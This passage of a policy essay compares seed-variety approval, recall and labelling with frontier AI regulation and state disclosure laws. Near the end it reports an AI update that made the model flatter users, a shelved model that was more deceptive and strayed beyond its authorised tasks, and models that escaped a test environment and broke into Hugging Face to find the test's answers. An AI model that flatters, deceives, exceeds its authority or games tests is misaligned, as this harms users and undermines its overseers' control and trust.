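Somebody outside the company needs to check that the developer is meeting its duties, such as watching for misuse and retesting. In Iowa, university researchers identified resistance that the firm's programme had missed. Such duties are easier to enforce if the approval expires, since a regulator can decline to renew it without first proving that the product did harm.

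### Recalling a model

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it faster than a seed merchant can clear its stock of a withdrawn variety. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Such a quick withdrawal depends on having an older version that is still safe to run.

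The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the US, the SAFE AI Act would allow similar emergency orders if Congress passed it. Even with this power, officials may hesitate to withdraw a model that runs hospital records and bank payments, just as British growers kept sowing wheats with a failed gene because there was too little seed of anything better. As more products depend on one model, its faults do more harm and withdrawing it causes more disruption. A regulator could reduce that disruption by requiring important customers to rehearse switching to another model.

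A recall can't reach every downloaded copy of a model's weights. A government could order large cloud companies and download sites to remove a published model, which would stop many casual users, but defenders would still have to protect the likely targets from private copies. Some defences work against every copy, though they take longer than switching off a server. For example, software makers can repair the flaws that a leaked model exploits, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

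## What slow approval costs

A recall can't undo every harm, so regulators have a reason to test for longer before release, but each extra season of trials also keeps good varieties from farmers. People notice the approval of a bad variety more than the delay of a good one, because nobody sees the grain that farmers would have harvested from a wheat still in trials. Much of the research on this loss comes from developing countries, where approval is often slow and farmers keep some varieties for decades.

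### How old Kenya's maize is

Varietal turnover is the speed at which farmers replace older improved varieties with newer ones. Kramer and Spielman, in *Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties*, distinguish it from adoption, which is a farmer's first switch from a traditional variety to one from a breeding programme. Researchers usually measure turnover by the average age of the varieties in the fields, weighted by area:

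$$A_t = \sum_i p_{it} R_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the share of the crop's area under variety $i$ in year $t$, and $R_{it}$ is the number of years since its release. If half the land is under a 4-year-old variety and half under a 20-year-old one, the average age is 12. The average rises by one year in any year when no farmer changes variety. For wheat, Tripp (1995), in *Seed Regulatory Frameworks and Resource-Poor Farmers*, cites average ages of 5 to 10 years across a sample of rich and poor countries.

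The maize varieties grown in Kenya are much older. *Varietal turn-over and their effect on yield and food security* (De Groote and Omondi, 2023) uses four national surveys, each covering between 1,340 and 1,650 maize-growing households.

| Survey year | Average age, all varieties (years) | Average age, improved varieties only (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21 | 11 |
| 2010 | about 31 | about 21 |
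| 2013 | 30 | 19 |

The column for improved varieties is more reliable, because local varieties have no release date, so the researchers had to assign them an age. Sales records suggest little has improved since. The average age of maize varieties sold in Kenya rose from 19.3 years in 2021 to 21.3 in 2025, according to SMIA's *Learnings and Insights Convening* (2025), slides from a programme that tests ways of marketing seed in Africa.

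### How much of this approval explains

A variety's age is counted from its release, so time spent in official trials doesn't add to it. Slow approval can raise the average age only indirectly, by leaving farmers with fewer new varieties to switch to. Kenyan farmers don't lack choice, though. SMIA counts 107 maize varieties from 21 companies on the market.

De Groote and Omondi don't list approval time among the main causes. They put more weight on the state-controlled Kenya Seed Company, which had more than half the market and charged much less than its competitors. A court had given it exclusive rights to many of the old favourites. Private firms had few late-ripening varieties for the highlands, where H614, a hybrid from 1986, still covered 40 per cent of the maize area in 2013. Households with access to farm advisers grew varieties about 14 years newer than those grown by similar households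 without access, though farmers who seek advice may be more interested in new seed anyway.

Farmers also gain little by switching to newer varieties. In breeders' trials, each year of progress added 53 to 79 kilograms per hectare. On the surveyed farms, after allowing for fertiliser, a variety one year newer yielded only about 4 kilograms more per hectare. A farmer who replaced a 20-year-old maize variety with a 10-year-old one could therefore expect about 40 extra kilograms on a yield of about 1,200, too little to notice from one season to the next.

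SMIA describes a shop experiment in which every variety was already on sale, so it measured demand separately from approval. Researchers stopped 1,790 farmers outside seed shops and gave some of them information about newer varieties. Among farmers who got nothing, 48 per cent bought one of the promoted varieties, compared with 55 per cent of those given information and 69 per cent of those given information and a 10 per cent discount. In a separate survey of 4,160 farmers, nearly half thought new varieties were more susceptible to damage in the field or in storage. On average, the farmers surveyed expected new hybrids to yield only about 5 per cent more in a good season.

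Kenya's approval system still has problems. AGRA's *Kenya SeedSAT PLR Recommendations 2022* (2023) reports that the two committees that evaluate and release varieties are short of money, and that applicants sometimes pay for their sittings, which can create a conflict of interest. Kramer and Spielman recommend simpler registration, along with credit, insurance and better advice for farmers. But faster approval alone would probably change little for maize in Kenya.

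### Release times across Africa

The African Seed Access Index, a research project that compares national seed industries, records how long approval takes from submission to release. *Cameroon Country Report 2024* (Mabaya, Bila and colleagues, 2025) gives approval times for 13 countries, from 11 months in Ghana to 36 in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. It also gives the ages of each country's three most commonly produced maize varieties. The table shows seven of the countries.

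| Country | Release time (months) | Cost of release (US dollars) | Ages of three leading maize varieties (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 11 | 28,710 | 14, 32, 14 |
| Zimbabwe | 13 | 837 | 12, 21, 14 |
| Uganda | 18 | 20,327 | 23, 11, 11 |
| Cameroon | 27 | 16,033 | 36, 33, 31 |
| Kenya | 28 | 3,910 | 37, 17, 19 |
| Nigeria | 30 | 13,955 | 15, 7, 6 |
| Mali | 36 | 14,775 | 28, 12, 25 |

Nigeria takes nearly three times as long as Ghana to approve a variety, yet its leading maizes are much younger. Across the ten countries with both figures, the correlation between release time and the average age of the three leading varieties is 0.03, though it rises to 0.5 when using only the variety listed first. Ten countries are too few to be conclusive, but the fastest and slowest systems differ by about two years while the ages differ by decades, which suggests that slow approval explains little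 of the difference in age.

*New index to develop seed sector reveals challenges* reports that approval took three years in Kenya in an earlier pilot of the index. If the two figures are comparable, Kenya has cut its approval time by about eight months, but the maize varieties on sale have still got older.

Cameroon has few new varieties to approve, so faster approval would make little difference. The council that releases varieties is required by law to meet twice a year, but it waits until it has enough applications. The whole country has one active maize breeder and none for rice, sorghum or soya.

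### Turkey opens its seed market

Approval mattered much more in Turkey, where the state kept out varieties that were plainly better than those it allowed. *Deregulating Technology Transfer in Agriculture* (Gisselquist and Pray, 1999) describes the case of wheat from CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre in Mexico. Turkish scientists had tested CIMMYT wheats from 1960 and seen higher yields, but the government treated these wheats as illegal. In 1965 a farmer called John Elisham obtained about 25 kilograms of CIMMYT seed, which an American aid official had smuggled from Pakistan in a diplomatic pouch. His field yielded more than four tonnes per hectare, twice as much as his neighbours'.

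In 1967 Turkey's agriculture minister waived the five-year testing rule and let in 20,000 tonnes of seed, mostly of Mexican wheats. Two seasons later these covered 8.9 per cent of the country's wheat area and produced 18 per cent of the crop, though some of the higher yield probably came from better land and more fertiliser. The haste probably also left some farmers with unsuitable seed, since officials chose the varieties for each district and farmers later chose very different ones.

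Between 1982 and 1984 the government made broader changes. It let companies run their own performance trials, cut the minimum testing period from three years to between one and three, and issued temporary permits more freely. It also stopped fixing seed prices and welcomed foreign investors. Registration stayed compulsory, so Turkey's experience is evidence about shortening approval rather than abolishing it.

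Turkey allowed 24 hybrid maizes in 1982 and had added 185 more by 1994, according to Gisselquist and Grether in *An Argument for Deregulating the Transfer of Agricultural Technologies to Developing Countries*. Over the same period, it added 74 hybrid sunflowers to the three it already allowed, and 70 soybeans to the two it already allowed.

Gisselquist and Pray estimated the value of the hybrids by comparing the years before and after the reform. They fitted an equation relating national maize yields from 1961 to 1991 to the share of land under private hybrids, fertiliser, rainfall and a steady time trend. From this they estimated that yields in 1990 to 1992 would have been 2.7 tonnes per hectare without the new hybrids, compared with an actual 4.13. After the extra cost of seed, harvesting and drying, the gain was 153 dollars per hectare, or 79 million dollars a year for the country, about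 a quarter of the value of the maize crop.

The calculation isn't quite consistent. In the equation, hybrids add 2.89 tonnes per hectare if they cover all the land, so a gain of 1.43 tonnes implies that they covered about half. But the cost estimate assumes 30 per cent. At that share, the same method gives a gain of 0.87 tonnes per hectare, a net gain of about 84 dollars per hectare and a national total of about 43 million dollars. The equation also omits irrigation because data were lacking, and the government subsidised hybrid maize seed by 12 to 38 per cent between 1987 and 1990.

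Gisselquist and Pray estimate the gain for sunflowers at 24 million dollars a year, from a simple comparison of average yields before and after the reform. Wheat gained 61 new varieties, but its yields showed no effect. Total Turkish crop and livestock production grew no faster after the reform than before. They also treat the costs of deregulation as close to zero without measuring what farmers lost on poor varieties.

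Even the lower maize figure is a large gain from a rule change that cost the state almost nothing. The gain was largest where foreign companies already had much better seed than the government allowed. It was hard to detect in wheat, where the state had been importing foreign varieties since 1967.

### China's flood of approvals

China later sped up approval on a much larger scale. For years the state ran the trials itself and had too few places for all the candidates. Around the time a revised seed law took effect in 2016, the government let large companies run trials of their own varieties and let groups of smaller companies pool their trials. National approvals of maize varieties rose from a few dozen in 2016 to around 800 in 2020.

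Breeders and officials complained that many of the new varieties were nearly identical, because companies had made small changes to a few popular hybrids and registered the results as new. Weak protection for the original breeders had made copying profitable, so the faster routes weren't the only cause. In 2021 the agriculture ministry tightened the standards for maize and rice, requiring candidates to differ from known varieties at more DNA markers and beat the check variety by a wider margin. A 2022 change to the seed law gave the breeder of an original variety some control over close copies.

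The Chinese case is also a reason for caution about Turkey's figures. A longer list can mean more choice, or it can mean the same maize under forty names, and a farmer can't tell which from the number. Counts of new varieties show that approval has become easier, but judging whether farmers gained requires data on yields, costs or what they choose to grow.

### Engineered crops in Canada and the European Union

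Canada approved its first herbicide-tolerant canola, a type of oilseed rape, in 1995, and within about fifteen years genetically engineered varieties made up more than 90% of the crop. The European Union grows only one engineered crop, the insect-resistant maize MON 810, which was authorised in 1998 and is grown mostly in Spain. In 2001, Pioneer applied for approval to grow another insect-resistant maize, 1507, in the EU. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Ministers were still divided the following year, and the Commission did not authorise the crop.

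The long delay over 1507 was due to politics rather than testing, since the EU's scientific advisers had published favourable opinions on it. EU law rests on the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Public trust was also low after the "mad cow" crisis of 1996, when the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved engineered crop for reasons other than safety, including land use, effects on rural society, and keeping other harvests free of engineered material. More than half have done so.

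Some of these reasons concern the kind of farming people want, which field trials cannot settle. The EU's losses are also hard to estimate. European rapeseed outyields Canadian canola, largely because most of it grows through the winter and has a longer season, so comparing national yields reveals little about the effect of the engineered trait.

Canada's quicker approvals also had costs, because approval in one country doesn't oblige customers in another to buy. Its regulators cleared an engineered flax called Triffid in the 1990s, but growers had it taken off the market because European buyers didn't want it. In 2009 inspectors in Europe found traces of it in Canadian shipments, and Canada temporarily lost most of its best export market for flax, even though Triffid had harmed nobody.

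Estimates of the cost of delay often come from people who want the crops approved. *The Cost of Delay* estimates that Kenya lost 20.4 billion shillings over five years, about 30 million dollars a year, from the late release of engineered maize, cotton and potatoes. Kilimo News' *Kenya Loses KSh 20.4 Billion Over Delayed Adoption of Biotech Crops* names the organisations behind the study, several of which promote agricultural biotechnology. The loss may be real, but the estimate depends on how fast the researchers assume farmers would have adopted the new seed, and Kenya's record with ordinary maize suggests they would have done so slowly.

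### Varieties that the tests shut out

Some varieties never get approved, however long the trials last. Landraces, the old local types that farmers have selected, vary from plant to plant and so fail the uniformity test. Mixtures that breeders create so that some plants might survive a disease or drought fail for the same reason. Fees also shut out varieties with small markets. In Cameroon, release costs about 16,000 dollars, which is 32 cents per hectare for a variety that farmers sow on 50,000 hectares and 320 dollars per hectare for one they sow on 50.

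Tripp found that the way countries developed and released varieties left poor farmers less likely to benefit. In Burundi, for example, an improved maize outyielded the local one but ripened too late for farmers' usual crop rotation. A trial that measured yield would have approved it and rejected the local maize, which farmers could use.

The EU has made exceptions. Since 2008, member states have been able to list "conservation varieties", which are landraces and other local types at risk of dying out, without official performance trials and with up to 10 per cent off-type plants. But the law caps the amount of seed sold and normally limits sales to the variety's home region. For wheat and maize, the seed of each variety may not exceed 0.3 per cent of the seed the country sows of that crop, or enough for 100 hectares if that is more. Since 2022, organic farmers have also been able to buy seed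 of deliberately mixed populations. The seller sends the authority a description and may start selling if the authority does not object within three months.

Kenya took a harsher approach, amending its seed law in 2012 to threaten farmers with fines or prison for saving, sharing and selling indigenous seed. The High Court struck down key sections of the law in November 2025, according to *Key anecdotes for Kenya and Africa's seed sector reforms* (Otieno, 2025), an opinion piece that welcomes the ruling.

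Approval rules can also protect firms whose products are already approved. Until the late 1980s, Bangladesh allowed imports only of approved models of power tiller, a small walk-behind tractor. Gisselquist and Grether report that dealers bought the two cheap approved models for $1,000 to $1,700 and sold them for more than $2,000. When the government dropped the list of approved models, the price fell to about $1,300.

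An AI approval law would raise the same problem for small developers, because a thorough safety evaluation costs about as much for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Europe's solution for seed, a cap on sales, works because an unusual wheat grown on 100 hectares can do damage only there. The number of users is a poor guide to an AI model's danger, since one person using a model that is good at breaking into computers may be enough to cause serious harm. Basing exemptions on tested abilities would be safer than basing them on the number of users.

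### When another year of trials pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that breeding raises yields by 1 per cent a year and farmers keep each variety for five seasons. If the office adds a year of trials, every new variety arrives a year late, and farmers lose 1 per cent in each of the five seasons, or 5 per cent of one season's crop in total.

Now suppose a bad variety would cost farmers 10 per cent of the crop for two seasons before they dropped it, or 20 per cent of a season's crop in all. If the extra year averts a 5 per cent chance of this, it saves 5 per cent of 20, which is 1 per cent. The delay costs five times as much as it saves. In general, if $g$ is the yearly gain from breeding, $n$ the number of seasons farmers keep a variety, $h$ the loss per season from a bad one and $m$ the number of seasons the loss lasts, the extra year pays only if the chance $p$ of a bad variety that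 it would catch satisfies

$$p > \frac{g\,n}{h\,m} = \frac{0.01 \times 5}{0.10 \times 2} = 0.25$$

To justify an extra season of trials, one candidate in four would have to be bad in a way that the existing trials miss and the extra season would reveal. Most of the disasters people remember don't fit this description. Another season of yield trials would not have caught the toxin in the Lenape potato or the new strain of rust in Britain.

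The calculation understates the benefit of longer trials, because a further season also helps the office choose between ordinary candidates and so raises the average quality of its list. If that added half a per cent to yields, it would offset half the yield lost to the delay, and the threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent. The threshold also falls if farmers gain less from new varieties than breeders' trials suggest. With the Kenyan farm figure of about 0.35 per cent a year in place of 1 per cent, and the other original assumptions unchanged, it would be about 9 per cent.

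### The same sum for AI models

A frontier model has a much shorter life than a wheat variety. Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 by 12 June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 by November, so each was the newest in the series for roughly two to three months. Older models stay available for longer because many businesses build on them. Claude 3 Opus, for example, came out in March 2024 and stayed in service until January 2026.

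A British-style two-year trial would therefore outlast eight or more generations of models. The newest model on sale in December 2026 would date from late 2024, though users would still have AI because developers would keep training new models while older ones were in the queue. Even the 30-day window in the June order is more than a third of the time for which a Fable model was the latest.

Whether a test is worth its delay also depends on how much better the next model is and how much harm the test prevents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people gain a billion dollars a month from using the best available model, that progress raises this gain by 5 per cent a month, and that each model stays the best for three months. Delaying a model by a month then costs users 50 million dollars a month, or 150 million over those three months.

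| Invented fault | Harm if the model is released | Chance above which a month's delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model is 10 per cent less useful for two weeks, then the company restores the old one | 50 million dollars | Never, since the delay costs three times the harm |
| Criminals use the model in a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks | 15 billion dollars | 1 per cent |
| A catastrophe across many countries | 1.5 trillion dollars | 0.01 per cent |

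For ordinary faults, delay makes even less sense for AI than for wheat, because the company can undo the release in days. The opposite is true for large harms. Most of the loss from large harms also falls on outsiders, so the developer and its customers will prefer a shorter delay than the public would.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to use because nobody can measure whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which would justify the month's delay, or 1 in 10 million, which wouldn't. Somebody who assumes a large enough harm can justify a delay of any length this way, while people who expect AI to cure diseases can reject any delay because patients would die waiting for the cures. Both sides have to show that the delay would change the outcome. As with Amodei's proposed wait, that depends on whether anybody uses the time for testing or strengthening defences.

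### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

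Users therefore waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new model. A breeder whose wheat fails after two seasons of trials has lost years of work on that line, but OpenAI had a successor ready within weeks. This case suggests that short product lives favor testing, because little is lost by rejecting a model when the next one is close behind. Short product lives are usually cited as a reason not to test, on the ground that the model will be out of date before the testers finish.

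This is one case, and OpenAI judged its own product. Outsiders can't tell whether its standard was strict enough, whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of the shelved model, or whether the company would have held back if a rival had been about to overtake it. OpenAI does say in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Under the table's invented figures, a compulsory one-month wait for each of ten releases would cost users 1.5 billion dollars. If testers instead worked while the developer was finishing each model, and rejected one of the ten, users would go two months without an improvement worth 15 per cent, at a cost of 300 million dollars. The saving depends on testers getting access to each model well before its launch date.

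## Information for buyers instead of permission to sell

A government can avoid delay altogether by letting companies sell any variety they describe accurately. Seed officials call this truth in labelling, and the United States is its best-known example. American growers aren't limited to an official list of permitted varieties, but they have to find out for themselves which ones are good.

### The American seed bag

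The Federal Seed Act requires the label on farm-crop seed to name the crop and usually the variety. The label must also state the share of seeds that sprout, the date of the sprouting test, and the percentages of pure seed, weed seed and debris. State inspectors take samples from dealers, test them by standard methods and can stop the sale of a lot that doesn't match its label. A breeder who wants exclusive rights to a variety must show that it is distinct, uniform and stable. This test is lighter than Europe's because the federal office relies on the breeder's data and doesn't grow the variety itself.

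The seed label doesn't give yield, so growers use state university trials. Companies usually choose which varieties to enter and pay a fee, so a grower can't tell whether a missing variety is new, unsuited to the state or poor. Growers also look at their neighbours' crops and stay with brands that have served them well. Some grow under contract for a buyer who chooses the variety.

A farmer who gets bad seed can sue, though seed bags usually limit the firm's liability to the price of the seed, and many states send the dispute to arbitration first. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled for two Michigan growers who had bought cabbage seed in 1972 that carried black leg, a fungal disease. The court held that the firm couldn't rely on the limit in its contract because the growers couldn't have seen the disease in the seed.

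### Public trials without a public veto

Australia doesn't require a performance test either, but growers and the federal government jointly fund the National Variety Trials to provide better information. *Factor analytic mixed models for the provision of grower information* (Smith, Ganesalingam and colleagues, 2014) describes the programme, which at that time ran more than 600 trials a year for about 5.5 million Australian dollars, or some 9,000 dollars a trial. The trials covered varieties already on sale and breeding lines close to release. The programme publishes the result of every trial, along with long-term averages for each region.

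Breeders also have a stake in how their varieties perform. Australian wheat breeders earn most of their income from a royalty on each tonne of grain that farmers sell, so a variety that fails on farms earns its breeder little.

Britain has a voluntary list of crop varieties as well as the compulsory one, and the voluntary list is much harder to get onto. About 50 new winter wheats pass the official tests each year, according to *Only the best varieties get tested in RL trials* (Gosling, 2024). In autumn 2024 the levy board sowed only 15 candidates alongside the 35 wheats it already recommended. Committees of farmers, agronomists, millers and others vote anonymously on which varieties enter these trials. About 80 per cent of the farmers who answered the board's latest review thought the number of varieties was about right.

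Britain's growers mostly follow the voluntary list, which is stricter than the compulsory merit test, but the list still relies on that test because its committees pick their candidates using data from the official trials. Without those trials, growers would have to pay for the early testing themselves or trust the breeders' own figures. In Australia, growers pay for this testing with help from taxpayers.

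### India's labelled seed

India's rules lie between the American and European ones, because companies may sell unreleased varieties as "truthfully labelled" seed if the labels are accurate. In 2012 India's Supreme Court confirmed that farmers who buy bad seed can take the company to a consumer commission, which is cheaper than an ordinary court. The farmer must still prove that the seed caused the crop to fail, often after the field has been cleared for the next crop.

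The draft Seeds Bill that the agriculture ministry published in November 2025 would stop companies from selling unreleased varieties by requiring them to register every variety first, after trials of its value for cultivation and use. Farmers' own varieties and seed grown only for export would be exempt, and farmers could still save, exchange and sell their seed as long as they didn't sell it under a brand name. Packets would carry a code for tracing the seed. The heaviest penalties would be a fine of three million rupees and three years in prison. Earlier bills with compulsory registration, from 2004 onwards, never became law.

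The draft would move India towards the European system just as private hybrids have become important in the country. If the trials had enough plots and staff, they would protect farmers from worthless varieties. Otherwise, a queue for testing would delay good hybrids that can now go straight on sale.

### Farmers as judges of their own fields

Supporters of labelling, such as Gisselquist and Grether, who argue for deregulation, start with the harm delay causes. Under a labelling rule, a new variety can reach farmers as soon as there is enough seed. Companies compete on results, and no committee protects the established ones. Farmers also know things a committee doesn't, such as which field floods, when labour is scarce and what the family likes to eat. A variety that does badly on average across the country may be the best choice for one valley, and refusing it nationally would take that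 choice away.

The Australian data support this last argument less than one might expect. In the 22 sets of trials that Smith and colleagues cite, lasting differences between varieties made up on average only 18 per cent of the genetic variation in yield. The other 82 per cent came from varieties responding differently to different environments, but about 95 per cent of that part changed with the season, and farmers can't predict next summer's weather any better than officials can. Only some 4 per cent of the total reflected a lasting advantage in a particular place, which is the part a farmer with local knowledge could use. Farmers do, however, know things about their soil, labour and cooking that yield trials don't measure.

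A farmer also can't learn much from one strip of each variety. Under the invented variances used earlier for trial plans, the standard error of the difference between two varieties after one season is one tonne per hectare. This leaves out the variety-by-site term because the farmer cares only about this field. A wheat that is truly 0.3 tonnes worse would come out ahead 38 per cent of the time, and one that is two tonnes worse about 2 per cent of the time. Farmers can therefore identify a very poor variety on their own, after losing yield on at least part of their land, but they need pooled trials to find ordinary improvements.

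The case for compulsory tests rests mainly on farmers who can't absorb the loss from a first failed crop. A grower with 500 hectares can try a new wheat on five of them, but a family that lives off half a hectare and borrowed money for the seed may have to sell a cow or the land itself after one failure. The family may not read the language on the packet, and a lawsuit or even a consumer complaint could cost more than the crop was worth. With official tests, the whole country shares the cost of finding out whether a variety is any good.

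However, compulsory tests don't cover all the seed these farmers sow. Tripp cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of seed in developing countries is saved by farmers themselves, compared with about 30 per cent in Britain. He also notes that private companies mostly serve commercial farmers. Private firms did bring hybrid pearl millet to poor farmers in India, but he thought such cases too rare to rely on. So the bigger problem for many poor farmers may be that nobody is breeding or selling anything suitable, which neither a label nor a listing would solve.

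### Comparing yields under the two systems

Differences in crop yields between the United States and the European Union have little to do with seed law, so they don't show whether American labels or European compulsory tests work better. The United States gets about 11 tonnes of maize per hectare and the European Union about 7, but American wheat yields about 3.4 tonnes and European wheat about 5.5. Much American wheat grows on dry plains, while American maize benefits from deep soils, warm summers and engineered traits that European farmers mostly can't plant.

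Bangladesh is a better case because it uses both rules. It requires official release for a few "notified" crops, including rice and wheat, but since the early 1990s companies have been able to import and sell varieties of other crops, including maize, after a simple registration. In 1990 farmers grew only a few thousand hectares of maize and harvested about one tonne per hectare. By 2010 they grew some 150,000 hectares, mostly hybrids from private companies, and harvested about six tonnes per hectare.

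The comparison between maize and wheat in Bangladesh still doesn't isolate the effect of compulsory testing. The fast-growing poultry industry needed feed, and much of the maize was grown on irrigated land in the dry season. Companies also have more reason to import hybrid maize seed, which farmers buy every year, than wheat seed, which farmers can save. The Bangladeshi figures are good evidence that maize did well without compulsory performance tests, but weak evidence that the tests held back wheat. Turkey changed its seed prices and import rules along with its approval rules, so the effects are hard to separate there too. China's many near-identical maize varieties show that counting new varieties isn't a reliable way to measure the effect of approval rules either.

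### When information is enough

Labels work when buyers can understand the information, can switch easily if the product disappoints, and bear most of the harm themselves. If any of these conditions is not met, accurate information may not prevent the harm.

| Product | Can the buyer understand the information? | Can the buyer switch cheaply? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-yielding wheat | Yes, if somebody publishes trials | Yes, next season, unless one bad harvest is ruinous | The farmer |
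| Wheat that spreads disease | Yes | Yes | The farmer and the neighbours |
| Poor chatbot | Only partly | Yes, within minutes | Mostly the user |
| Model that helps strangers attack others | Yes, and so can attackers | Yes, but users have no reason to | The victims |

Information for buyers is enough to protect a large British or Australian farm from a low-yielding wheat, but it is much less adequate for a family with half a hectare. The right rule for the same seed can therefore differ between countries.

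A wheat that is susceptible to rust may suit a farmer who sprays it. But if the farmer sprays too late, the field releases spores that infect other people's crops, and the label doesn't protect them. Even the United States stops relying on labels in such cases. State laws ban the sale of seed that contains the worst weeds, even if the label lists them. From 1918, federal and state crews destroyed hundreds of millions of barberry bushes, because the fungus that causes stem rust in wheat breeds on them. For much of the twentieth century, California told cotton growers in the San Joaquin Valley which type to plant, since mixed fibre would have spoiled the reputation of the whole district's crop.

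Chatbot users can switch easily, but they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a wrong one. Published comparisons help them as university trials help growers. Children are a harder case, and California has gone beyond disclosure to protect them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a harmed child or a parent sue.

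If a model helps attackers, an accurate label may make things worse. A published score for breaking into computers helps defenders prepare for attacks, but it also helps criminals choose a model. The buyer is satisfied and the victim never had the chance to read the label, so the information can help only by reaching someone other than the buyer, such as an official with the power to act or a court that can make the developer pay damages.

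### What three states require of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier AI that share most of their wording. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The laws define that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes by the model, or the model escaping human control.

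| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required of large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million, then 3 million for later violations | 1 million, then 3 million for later violations |

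New York and Illinois keep California's 24-hour limit for reporting incidents that put somebody in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York is setting up an oversight office that can write further rules, and large developers will pay its running costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut its penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. A million-dollar penalty would be 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a developer at the revenue threshold.

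Illinois went furthest. Auditors under its law must meet competence standards and pass conflict-of-interest checks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Akerman compares the transparency rules to "buyer beware", because the state leaves the public and others to judge what the companies publish.

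A seed label is in some ways stricter than the reports AI developers publish. Every bag lists the same kinds of figures, measured by the same method, and an inspector can repeat the test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, but the contents required of all developers are mostly basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, but they design the assessments themselves, so two companies can both comply without publishing results that a reader could compare.

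### The first year of the Californian law

The first dispute came a month after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that it judged this model couldn't. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

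California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and only requires it to follow the plan and be honest about it. The case also shows a weakness of letting sellers write the terms, since they can then argue about what the terms mean. A seed merchant can't argue about what "germination" means because the testing rules define it.

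In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. But a state emergency official said at a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report.

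*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some incidents need not be reported. Three state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of these require actual harm, such as injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials would often have to investigate to know whether these conditions hold, although reports are supposed to tell them what to investigate. Even a compulsory report needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description.

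The public learned of the break-in because the two companies disclosed it. OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

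An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have done more. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which was narrowed before it became law. An analysis by the California Assembly lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

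It is hard to say how much the law has changed what companies do because, as its own text acknowledges, the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before it passed. It did turn those voluntary promises into legal duties, so the Midas Project could allege a violation. Large developers must also send the state regular risk summaries for models they use internally, but these are confidential, so they can inform officials but not buyers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, though it recommends fuller reporting of serious incidents and more capacity to check companies' claims. In September 2026 California passed two more bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale says create a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organizations.

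### Disclosure, liability and the charge of capture

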